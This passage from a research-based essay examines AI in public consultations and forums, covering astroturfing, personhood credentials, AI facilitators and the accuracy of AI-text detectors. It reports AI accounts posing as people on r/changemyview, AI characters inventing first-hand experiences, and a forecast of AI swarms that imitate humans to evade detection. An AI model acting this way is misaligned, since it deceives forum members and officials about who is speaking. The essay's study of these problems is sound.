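Social media companies faced this problem before governments did, and they mostly stopped relying on the content of posts to detect it. Facebook began using the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, explained that the company removes groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Their posts may be true and break no other rule.

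Investigators look at the accounts and their conduct. They might find that forty accounts praising an exemption to the rent cap all opened in the same week, log in through one server and claim to live in a city that none of them has ever connected from. A rule against such fake accounts would allow a tenant to polish a post with an LLM but would prohibit paid staff from writing original posts under false names. It is therefore much closer to what an official counting supporters needs than a rule about AI.

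Some evidence suggests that checking provenance can catch AI-written comments that readers miss. Reddit's spam filters apparently caught most of the Zurich team's accounts on r/changemyview, although the team said no user had raised the possibility of AI.

Judging conduct is also difficult. A tenants' union that asks its members to post at six o'clock on Thursday is coordinated too, so the company has to decide whether its members are authentic. Outsiders usually can't check that decision, because only the company holds the login records. Governments running consultations have far less information. Weiss describes a typical comment form as a text box, a place to attach a file and a button.

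Better AI agents may also weaken the evidence of astroturfing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that cooperate while adaptively imitating how people behave together. If each agent has its own schedule, habits and contacts, investigators lose the clues that come from accounts acting in step, though they would still have those from shared servers, payments and sign-ups. The paper is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the outcome is not fixed.

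### Giving no weight to numbers

The simplest remedy is for officials to ignore the number of comments. US agencies can mostly do this, because their legal duty concerns the substance of comments. If one letter and a million copies of it count the same, nobody gains by sending the copies. This remedy also lets commenters remain anonymous.

In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies consider software to group identical and nearly identical comments. It also wanted people to be able to report comments falsely submitted in their names and have the names removed. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2022) drew on the research behind that advice. The three categories in its title overlap, but a comment can fall into just one of them. A form letter from a real union member is a mass comment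 but need not be computer-generated or carry a false name, and a single forged letter is malattributed but may be neither mass nor computer-generated.

Grouping software is most useful against copies. To group variations written by an LLM, it has to compare meanings, and it may group a letter that makes one new point with letters that make only familiar ones. The Conference reopened the subject in October 2026 with its request for information.

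Ignoring numbers disadvantages people who have a stake in a decision but no technical argument to offer. A tenant who writes only "I can't afford another increase" gives the city useful information, and it matters whether ten or ten thousand tenants could say the same. Some officials also can't ignore the total. The Ohio board had to decide whether a project served the public interest, and legislators have good reason to care how many constituents are angry.

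Officials could measure opinion in other ways. Kreps and Kriner suggest polls and town meetings, and the Brennan Center recommends regular surveys of people whom an agency already knows, such as those who receive a benefit. A random sample of 1,000 residents measures support to within about three percentage points, however many letters arrive. Letters used to show who cared enough to act, because they took effort to write. A survey shows this less clearly, since it also collects answers from people who had never thought about the subject.

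### Checking who sent it

An agency that wants a trustworthy total can check senders cheaply by contacting a random sample, as the air district did in California. If 5% of the names on a set of letters are forged and the agency reaches 100 of the people named, the chance of reaching at least one victim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only 33 answer, the chance is still about 82%. Finding one victim doesn't show how many others there are, but it is a reason to look harder.

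Checking whether a name exists isn't enough. It would have caught most of the fakes in Ohio, which apparently used invented names, but not the 1.4 million names from the data breach, because those belonged to real people who had never heard of the campaign.

A stricter system would require everyone to log in with an official identity. Schmitz and colleagues favour this for the most exposed services and note that more than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity. Officials could then enforce a limit on submissions per person. But people without identity documents would be unable to comment, and others might keep quiet. A tenant complaining about a landlord, or a nurse about a hospital, may write only if nobody can trace the comment to them.

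Personhood credentials are an attempt to limit how often each person is counted without requiring their name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed them to let people show online services that they are real people and not AIs without disclosing personal information. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties: a user, an issuer and a service provider.

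1. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It might examine a passport or, in some schemes, scan an iris.
2. The applicant's phone creates a long random secret, s. The issuer adds a scrambled version of s to a public list, without learning s itself.
3. To comment on a proposal with the identifier d, the phone calculates a tag, t = H(s, d). H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to run backwards.
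4. The phone sends the comment, the tag and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of cryptography that convinces the agency that the tag comes from some secret on the list without revealing which one.

If someone comments twice on the same proposal, both comments carry the same tag, and the agency rejects or merges the second. The person's tag is different on another proposal, and nobody can tell that the two tags belong to one person. The agency learns that a human being sent the comment and hasn't already been counted, but not who they are.

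Such a credential doesn't prove who wrote a comment, which is fine for counting support. It also doesn't prove that the holder believes the comment. People could rent out their credentials, but fraud would be far more expensive if it required renting them. At a hypothetical price of five dollars each, 8.5 million rented credentials would have cost the broadband campaign $42.5 million, ten times what it spent. The check in the first step matters most, because someone who can collect credentials from three issuers can comment three times. The basic credential doesn't show where its holder lives, so the Ohio board couldn't have used it to identify the solar farm's neighbours unless an issuer had also certified that.

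The main drawback is reduced access. Some people have no smartphone, and others won't let a stranger scan their eyes. An issuer that wrongly refuses or cancels a credential shuts that person out of every forum that requires one, which gives a company or government a good deal of power. On a discussion site, the operator would have to set d separately for each thread. Otherwise one tag would link all of a user's posts, including those from a throwaway account opened to discuss an illness.

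### Fees and other friction

Governments that need to act quickly usually make it harder to submit anything, and they had already done so in 14 of the 84 flooding cases. Japanese authorities blocked submissions by internet address during one consultation, and Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests. These measures are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to contain most surges. But they disproportionately deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, and they do little about longer letters. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from bots, but they no longer do so reliably. Requiring people to appear in person still works against software, but it makes participation harder for anyone who is ill, at work or looking after children.

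A one-dollar fee on each comment would almost certainly have stopped the student in 2017, who would have owed $7.7 million. The industry campaign could still have sent nearly three million messages on the same $4.2 million budget, paying the fee on top of its 47 cents a message. Every genuine commenter would also have had to pay, most of them with a card that carries their name.

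## What AI participation does to a discussion

An AI comment may be accurate and honestly labelled and still change how other members of a forum behave. People who want to exclude AI fear that members will stop answering one another once machines join in. People who would judge comments by their content expect a better discussion, because a machine can supply points that the members missed. Until recently there was little evidence for either prediction. Friess and colleagues reviewed 171 studies of AI in online discussion, collected in mid-2022. Of these, 115 concerned rationality, often by mapping or sorting arguments, and few concerned equality or whether people respond to one another.

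AI can enter a discussion in different ways. The members may or may not know that it is AI. It may be a participant with opinions about the rent cap, or a facilitator that prompts quiet people to contribute. It may also add to what people say or take their place. For example, a bot adds to the discussion between the tenant and the owner if it points out that nobody has mentioned roof repairs, but it replaces the tenant if it argues the tenant's side while the tenant is at work.

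### Bots that add arguments and replies

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Participants chatted for ten minutes in groups of four or five about whether healthcare should use AI. A bot compared each chat with a list of arguments the researchers had collected from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation.

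The researchers named the bot "Alex" in some groups, which made it look like another participant, and "Alex (Moderator)" in others. The second experiment, whose results are in the table, added two names that identified the bot as an AI. The last two columns give the difference from groups without a bot in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

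| Name shown | Arguments per group | Arguments per person | Felt that the discussion was representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15* | −0.19* |

The bot was most useful as a moderator. Plain "Alex" also raised the number of arguments per person in the first experiment, but the second experiment did not replicate that result. Labeling the bot as an AI made no significant difference, which is encouraging for disclosure rules. However, the moderator's effect was about a third smaller with the label, and the experiment could not measure that gap precisely.

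The gain in arguments may mean less than it seems. Vuk and colleagues excluded the bot's messages from their count, but they counted only arguments on the list that the bot drew from. The bot posted three arguments, and groups with a bot mentioned one or two more than groups without, so people may have just repeated or answered what it had posted. That is still useful if the group had overlooked the point. But participants did not think they had seen a wider range of viewpoints, and under three of the bot's four names they felt that the discussion represented people less well. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's points felt like interruptions because it chose them without regard to how they fitted the exchange.

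A bot can also answer people whom nobody else answers. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 American students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. Three threads had no AI. In the other six, an AI agent got a chance to reply after every two human comments. Three of these had generic agents, and three had agents that wrote as an invented person. All the agents had ordinary display names, though the consent form warned every student that AI might take part.

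Without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% with generic agents and 21% with invented characters. Part of this drop is automatic, because the AI's own replies are counted. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that quick answers keep people in a discussion, because students who heard back within five minutes usually posted again. But the AI replies apparently did not keep more people talking, since the share who posted a second time was about the same without AI (56%), with generic agents (55%) and with characters (58%).

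Generic agents also seem to have drawn some attention away from other students. In those threads, each student replied to other students 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.48 times without AI, and nearly half of students' replies went to an AI agent. The invented characters did not have this effect. But students in generic threads felt more heard (5.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), and students' posts resembled one another less in both kinds of AI thread. With three threads per condition, one unusual conversation could account for differences of this size.

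The invented characters used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, although no agent has ever been to a Thanksgiving dinner. That did little harm here, but in a discussion of damp flats the same method would produce the kind of false first-hand accounts that r/changemyview's moderators complained about.

### Facilitators and mediators

A facilitator doesn't need an opinion or a life story. Researchers often test facilitators with a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which each member of a group holds different facts and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. In Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues' *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), 281 five-person groups chose a city to host a sporting event. Some had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or an LLM facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator knew any facts about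 the cities. The LLM posted every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members directly.

Groups with an LLM facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the LLM groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. However, 23% of the LLM groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the LLM groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Participants rated the LLM better than the human facilitator at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. One said that being called on "singled me out".

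Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) later got a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Their facilitator intervened only when an LLM judged that it would help, by summarising the discussion, prompting a silent member or arguing against an early consensus. It too had no access to the right answer. Groups with a facilitator agreed on the right candidate 56.5% of the time, against 32.6% without one. The facilitator helped equally whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but people preferred the shared version.

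Better timing and a newer model may explain the improvement, but the later puzzle was also easier. Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that every member first favoured the same wrong city. In the later experiment, the members' information pointed to different candidates, so they had a reason from the start to share what they knew. A neighbourhood where everyone shares one mistaken belief about the rent cap is closer to the harder puzzle.

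Public questions also seldom have one right answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes groups of three deciding a question of this kind, how to divide money among charities. Participants felt about as satisfied and as well heard with an LLM facilitator as without one.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler et al. (2024) gave an AI a larger role. Their "Habermas Machine" writes a statement on behalf of a group whose members disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains the procedure.

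1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
2. One LLM drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election among the members selects the winners.
4. The members rank the leading statements, and the group gets back the one that did best.
5. The members criticise that statement, and the system repeats the process using their criticisms.

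The study's 5,734 UK participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a modest preference of just over 56%. Groups that worked with the AI's statements were less divided afterwards, but groups whose members had only read each other's opinions were not. The revised statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms.

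Critics question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise already implies a view of what deliberation is for. If the tenant and the owner both endorse the statement "Rents should be fair and buildings well kept", they have found common ground, but the council still doesn't know whether to cap the rent.

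The members of such a group write to the machine and comment on its draft, so the tenant never has to answer the owner. People who value reciprocity will count that as a loss even if the statement is excellent. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The convergence in members' opinions is also hard to interpret, since fluent text can change opinions without anyone understanding the other side better.

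### Help with people's own words

AI can also assist a discussion between people without joining it. In a 2023 study led by Lisa Argyle, an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during online political discussions without changing the writer's position. According to Vuk and colleagues, people then rated the conversations more highly and had more respect for their opponents' right to a view.

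Other tools produced more mixed results. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans in groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, everyone had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a comment.

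The tools benefited people writing comments. All four made comments longer, from an average of 18.8 words to 28.6 with the chatbot. The conversation starters spread participation more evenly, and people with the chatbot or the suggested replies said such help would make them more likely to join online discussions. But none of the tools made the discussion better for readers. Comments seemed less informative and of lower quality in the groups with the chatbot or the starters, and dislikes rose with every tool. Møller and colleagues also report a spill-over, in which later comments in a thread got worse, including those by people who had not used the AI.

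This looks like a commons problem, in which using the tool benefits each writer but harms everyone who reads the thread. A rule based only on whether one person's use was reasonable would miss it. But particular designs may be causing the problem. The chatbot and the starters got the worst ratings for quality, while replies written with the suggestion tool were the only ones that did not score below the control group. With the suggestion tool, however, people chose an agreeing reply 49% of the time and a disagreeing one 21% of the time. A tool that makes agreement the easiest thing to write would not suit a forum that depends on members challenging each other.

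### Suspicion and staying away

In Møller and colleagues' study, participants in groups with AI tools guessed that about 40% of the others were using AI, while those in groups without tools guessed 14%. Of those offered the chatbot, 94% used it at least once, but only 13–16% of their comments overlapped directly with its text. People noticed AI use, but their worst reactions may have been to copied text.

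Suspicion of AI use can damage a discussion by itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust even among those who already suspected it. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalise text they think is AI-written when they believe they are reading a mix of human and AI text. Most forums are now mixed in this way. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing assistant for mental health forums, participants expected that once such tools were common, people would doubt replies written without AI. Something similar happened on Hacker News, where a user decided that a patient reply had been wasted on a machine, although the other person denied using AI.

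Keeping AI out of a discussion does not necessarily stop participants from suspecting its presence. In the Thanksgiving experiment, 61% of students in the human-only threads thought that someone in their thread was an AI, compared with 66% and 64% in the threads that had one. The warning on the consent form probably explains much of this. For a forum with a human-only rule, this means members get the benefit of human company only if they believe the other members are human.

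AI involvement may discourage some people from joining a discussion at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans. Each read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to a human and three to an AI. People were 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) less interested in taking part when the AI did the work, and they expected a lower-quality discussion. They were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, which is where many researchers think it has most to offer.

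The average effect was small, but it varied a great deal between people. Reluctance was greatest among those who saw large risks in AI and absent among those who saw large benefits. A city that advertised an AI facilitator for its hearing on rents might therefore lose the residents most worried about AI. The survey's respondents had never tried the AI it described, and experience may soften their views, but residents have to decide whether to attend before they have that experience. Experiments on live discussions cannot detect this loss because everyone in them has already agreed to take part.

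### Discussions without people

If AI replaces human speakers, the main danger may be that everyone says much the same thing. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit discussions and scored how similar the comments in each thread were, with higher scores meaning less variety. Human threads scored 0.225, compared with 0.541 for generic GPT-5.2 and 0.458 for GPT-5.2 playing invented characters. The AI comments were also much less toxic. Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, scored 0.321, lower than GPT-5.2 in either role, perhaps because its agents run on different models.

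*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares deliberation among LLMs with deliberation among people. Their contributions scored almost the same on a four-point quality index, 2.94 for the LLMs and 2.98 for the people. But the people's opinions were nearly three times as far apart as the LLMs' before deliberation (18.8 against 6.5) and more than twice as far apart afterwards. A moderator who judged the content of one comment at a time would see no difference, and could notice the missing views only by looking at the whole set of comments.

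*Habermolt* (2026) nevertheless proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with a good AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and few have the time. A representative could widen the discussion by speaking for a tenant with two jobs who would otherwise say nothing. Whether it did would depend on how faithfully it kept to the tenant's opinions instead of drifting to the model's usual ones. Even if it was faithful, the tenant would still not have heard from a neighbour.

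### AI in working forums

Experiments last minutes or days, so evidence from real forums is valuable even when it is messy. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI-text detector over long comments from 51 Reddit communities, including r/changemyview, between 2022 and 2024. They compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of apparently machine-written and human comments in the same community and month. The two groups' scores did not differ consistently in 76 of 102 comparisons. The apparently machine-written comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one.

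Reddit's readers, then, did not generally penalize such comments, but beyond that the result is weak. Ten of the 26 differences came from a relationship advice community and seven from r/teenagers, where some dated from before ChatGPT. The early flagged comments there were repetitive and unpunctuated, and some may not be LLM text in the usual sense. La Cava and colleagues also did not match comments by topic or by their authors' popularity. Above all, votes record what readers thought of a comment, not whether they replied to it or stopped writing themselves.

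Community Notes, on the social network X, gives AI a narrower job. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and X shows a note widely once volunteers have rated it helpful. AI systems may now propose notes, but people still do the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that this arrangement supported 86% growth in the notes X shows widely. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no human had proposed one, and people kept writing notes, often on fast-moving topics. Volunteers' time limits the system, because people must rate each additional draft. Since February 2026, X has also let its own LLM, Grok, draft notes that volunteers improve with ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

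### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table sorts the main experiments by the AI's role in the discussion and by whether people could tell which contributions came from it. It omits Tessler et al. because they compared the AI's statements with human ones and did not test the effect of disclosing the AI's involvement.

| Part played by the AI | Declared | Not declared |
|---|---|---|
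| Facilitator that adds prompts | Vuk and colleagues: 8% more arguments. Alsobay and colleagues: more facts, no better decisions | Vuk and colleagues: 13% more arguments |
| Participant that adds comments | Vuk and colleagues: no significant gain per person | Vuk and colleagues: a gain in one experiment of two. Chakraborty and colleagues: fewer unanswered posts |
| Help with people's own comments | No test in these studies | Møller and colleagues: longer comments, lower ratings |
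| Speaker in place of people | Simulations only | No test in these studies |

Only Vuk and colleagues varied both the role and the label in one experiment, and only for ten minutes on a topic that few people argue about. None of these experiments followed a group whose members disagreed strongly and had to live with the result. The Zurich team's accounts did join real arguments on r/changemyview, but the team measured deltas, not how the discussions went.

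With its members' consent, a forum could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning new threads to have no AI, a declared AI participant or a declared AI facilitator. Over several months, it could then count how many members were still posting and how often they replied to one another. The count would have to include members who left when they heard about the trial, because no experiment so far has been able to track them.

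## Can anyone tell what is AI-written?

A forum can apply a provenance test only if somebody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a comment. Moderators, readers and software all miss some AI-written comments and wrongly flag some that people wrote entirely themselves. Outside experiments, usually nobody finds out about these mistakes.

### What moderators look for

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators about their AI rules, and the moderators also described how they looked for AI-generated content. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Together the moderators ran more than 100 communities, the largest with over 32 million members, and two of them worked on r/changemyview. The interviews show how moderators enforce such rules, but not how most moderators feel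 about AI.

Twelve of the fifteen moderators relied on the text itself, such as stock phrases or repeated points. Six looked at the account, including its age and any sudden change in its writing style. One r/changemyview moderator said that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's replies. Four moderators noticed when a post ignored their forum's usual way of writing, and four looked for factual mistakes. A moderator of r/museum, for instance, would be suspicious of a post about a sixteenth-century French academic painter nobody had heard of. Lloyd and colleagues left out the more specific signs so as not to help people evade detection.

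Checking for these signs is slow. An r/AskHistorians moderator complained that people can post such text very quickly, while a moderator has to read all of it to judge it. Six moderators also pasted posts into detectors, but they didn't trust the results enough to act on them without other evidence. Two had found the detectors worst on short texts, and one of them said the software had flagged every poem. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator said the team might watch an account for a while before acting, since a wrongly banned member may never come back.

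The paper's title comes from an r/news moderator who removed the obvious cases and assumed that many others got through. That guess is hard to check, because moderators don't find out about the AI comments they miss. They seldom learn about their false accusations either, since an innocent user who protests looks much like a guilty one. A moderator can therefore trust an unreliable sign for years. Lloyd and colleagues were concerned that most of the fifteen moderators trusted their methods and seemed unaware that these might be biased. The r/changemyview moderators learned about the Zurich team's accounts only when the team wrote to them.

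### How well readers guess

Ordinary readers do little better than chance. In six experiments, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions, like those on dating or job sites, and asked which ones an AI had written. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, participants were right 50–52% of the time. Many shared the same rules of thumb, such as that a person is more likely to write "I", use contractions and mention family. But a model that has learned from people's writing sounds the way they expect a person to sound. In another experiment that the paper cites, teaching people what to look for raised accuracy only to about 55%.

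People who often write with LLMs are much better at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them AI-written. Four rarely used LLMs, or never used them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, and they were confident in their answers. The five who often used LLMs for writing caught 92.7% and flagged about 4% of the human articles. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

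Russell and colleagues also asked the freelancers to explain each verdict. Those who seldom used LLMs took unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of AI, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI. Heavy users knew which ordinary words LLMs overuse and that people make more mistakes. This kind of skill can become outdated. One of the five caught every article by Anthropic's Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that tested Claude. The majority vote compensated for such errors, but it requires five people per text. At the study's rate of $2 per judgement, five votes on each of r/changemyview's 7,000 daily comments would cost $70,000 a day. The freelancers judged professional journalism, and the researchers make no claim about social media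 posts.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help as much as knowing LLMs. To test whether members of health forums could police AI-written advice themselves, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, showed people advice about diabetes and back pain, some of it from an LLM. They found little evidence that people could tell the difference, and neither brief training nor living with the condition made them better at it. If the same is true of housing, being a tenant won't help someone recognize a comment from an invented tenant.

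A community that practises constantly can do better than chance, but it may also become too suspicious. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real, so its evidence is not about text. Elmas could check the members' collective verdicts on 285 posts because the person who posted each item knew the answer and told it privately to a bot, which later published it. The verdicts were right 72.3% of the time. Members missed 24 of the 119 AI items and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI.

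The odds of members mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year. Members also seemed to catch more of the AI items, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They had become more inclined to suspect AI but no better at recognising it, even though they saw the right answers afterwards, which forum moderators seldom do. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason relied on how the item looked or sounded, while only 4% tried to trace it to its source. A forum comment usually has no source to trace, so its readers have even less evidence to judge by.

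### What detectors measure

Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word of a text is. Since LLMs tend to choose likely words, a predictable text gets a high score. Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues used on Reddit comments, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. If the altered versions are much less probable, it treats that as a sign of machine writing. Other detectors, including Pangram, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text. Both types produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is labelled AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI text.

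The best detectors now make hardly any mistakes on long, unedited English text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words, written by 99 established authors before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), most of them fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that an LLM wrote from a simple prompt.

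General-purpose models have caught up with these specialised tools. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, simply asked models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English texts by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but the main finding is that rival models are as good as its product. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, checking 1,000 documents costs $27, so screening r/changemyview's daily comments would cost at most about $190, compared with $70,000 for the five human experts.

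These figures are for texts that average 751 words and come mostly from published benchmarks. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, Gemini flagged as AI-written 0.5% of those Pangram judged to be human. Desai and colleagues note that some of these may be AI-written, since nobody can verify who wrote them. People can also alter AI text so that detectors miss some of it.

### Short comments and edited ones

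Most forum comments are much shorter than 751 words, so they give a detector less evidence. Suppose a detector averages the evidence from each word, and the words are independent of one another. The spread of scores among human texts then shrinks with the square root of their length, so it is √(750/50), or about 3.9, times as wide for 50-word comments as for 750-word essays. A threshold three standard deviations above the average human essay wrongly flags about one essay in 740. For human-written comments, the same threshold is only 0.77 standard deviations above the average, and the detector wrongly flags 22% of them.

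Words in real text aren't independent, but *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports the same kind of widening. If the average score also changes with length, the detector may miss more AI text instead of falsely accusing more people. The paper argues for software that gives no verdict when a text is too short. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it correctly cleared averaged 421. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

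Good commercial tools are less affected. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on human texts from before 2020 and on AI imitations of them. Among human product reviews of about 80 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5%, Originality.ai 1.7%, GPTZero 2.4%, and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, 31%. The low error rates are partly due to the method, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of text after seeing which texts were AI-written. Pangram's threshold, for example, was 0.0077 for product reviews and 1.0 for novels. A forum doesn't know which posts are AI-written, so it can't choose thresholds this way and would probably get worse results. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival tool, describes Pangram 4 as especially weak on short passages of mathematical writing.

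La Cava and colleagues excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million Reddit comments. A forum that used the same cutoff would have no verdict on three-quarters of its comments.

Editing causes a different problem, because a comment that a person wrote and an LLM edited is not clearly human-written or AI-written. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, studied the reports that scientists write on one another's papers. Several conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish a report but not to write one. The researchers had LLMs improve the grammar and flow of reports from 2017 or earlier. Pangram flagged none of the original reports and GPTZero flagged 1%. After polishing, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the reports "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, although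 both tools also had a "mixed" label. If a conference had 75,000 reports, all polished within the rules, an error rate of 3% would produce 2,250 false accusations.

If the conference banned polishing too, the detectors would miss some polished reports by classifying them as human. LessWrong exempts light editing, so its problem is that detectors can flag permitted posts, while Hacker News bans AI editing, so its problem is that they can miss banned edits. Saha and colleagues found similar error rates for reports translated by an LLM, a use that many forums want to allow.

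A "mixed" verdict from a detector is weaker evidence of AI use than an "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on university application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI use raised both detectors' false positive rates, and GPTZero's grew tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts. The EA Forum's automatic labels include bands for partly AI-written posts, and authors have the most reason to dispute those labels.

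Newer models may be able to make a more useful distinction, between who supplied a text's ideas and who worded it. When Desai and colleagues tested texts in which a person had the ideas and an LLM worded them, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI wording 81% of the time and the human ideas 99% of the time. A forum could use such a verdict to spare the second-language tenant whose arguments are all her own, though it would not show whether she had checked the LLM's sentences or still agreed with them.

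### What a flag is worth

Even a small error rate can produce mostly false accusations if few comments are AI-written. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, and that 5% of them are AI-written. This share is the base rate, p. Let s be the share of AI comments that a judge catches, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of human comments that the judge wrongly flags. The share of flagged comments that really are AI-written is then

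sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are AI-written. A moderator who flags 60% of AI comments and 30% of human ones would flag 30 AI comments and 285 human ones, so about 10% of the flags would be right. A hypothetical detector that flags 90% of AI comments and 1% of human ones would flag 45 AI comments and about 10 human ones, so about 83% of its flags would be right.

The table repeats the calculation with rates measured by Russell and colleagues, Elmas, and Jabarian and Imas. For the detectors, s is the average over the four AI models in the test. The last column gives the result if only 1% of comments are AI-written.

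| Judge and material | s | f | AI comments flagged, of 50 | Human comments flagged, of 950 | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who seldom write with LLMs, on articles | 56.7% | 52% | 28 | 494 | 5% | 1% |
| RoBERTa, on 80-word reviews | 66.4% | 30.6% | 33 | 291 | 10% | 2% |
| r/RealOrAI members, on images and videos | 79.8% | 33.1% | 40 | 315 | 11% | 2% |
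| One heavy LLM user, on articles | 92.7% | 4% | 46 | 38 | 55% | 19% |
| GPTZero, on 80-word reviews | 96.8% | 2.4% | 48 | 23 | 68% | 29% |
| Pangram, on 80-word reviews | 99.6% | 0.5% | 50 | 5 | 91% | 67% |

Readers who seldom write with LLMs do no better than chance at spotting AI-written comments. A single expert reader who catches nearly all AI-written comments is still wrong about almost half the people they accuse. The detector Pangram does well when 5% of comments are AI-written, but when 1% are, people wrote a third of the comments it flags. On a forum with 7,000 short comments a day, 1% of them AI-written, that would mean about 35 false accusations daily.

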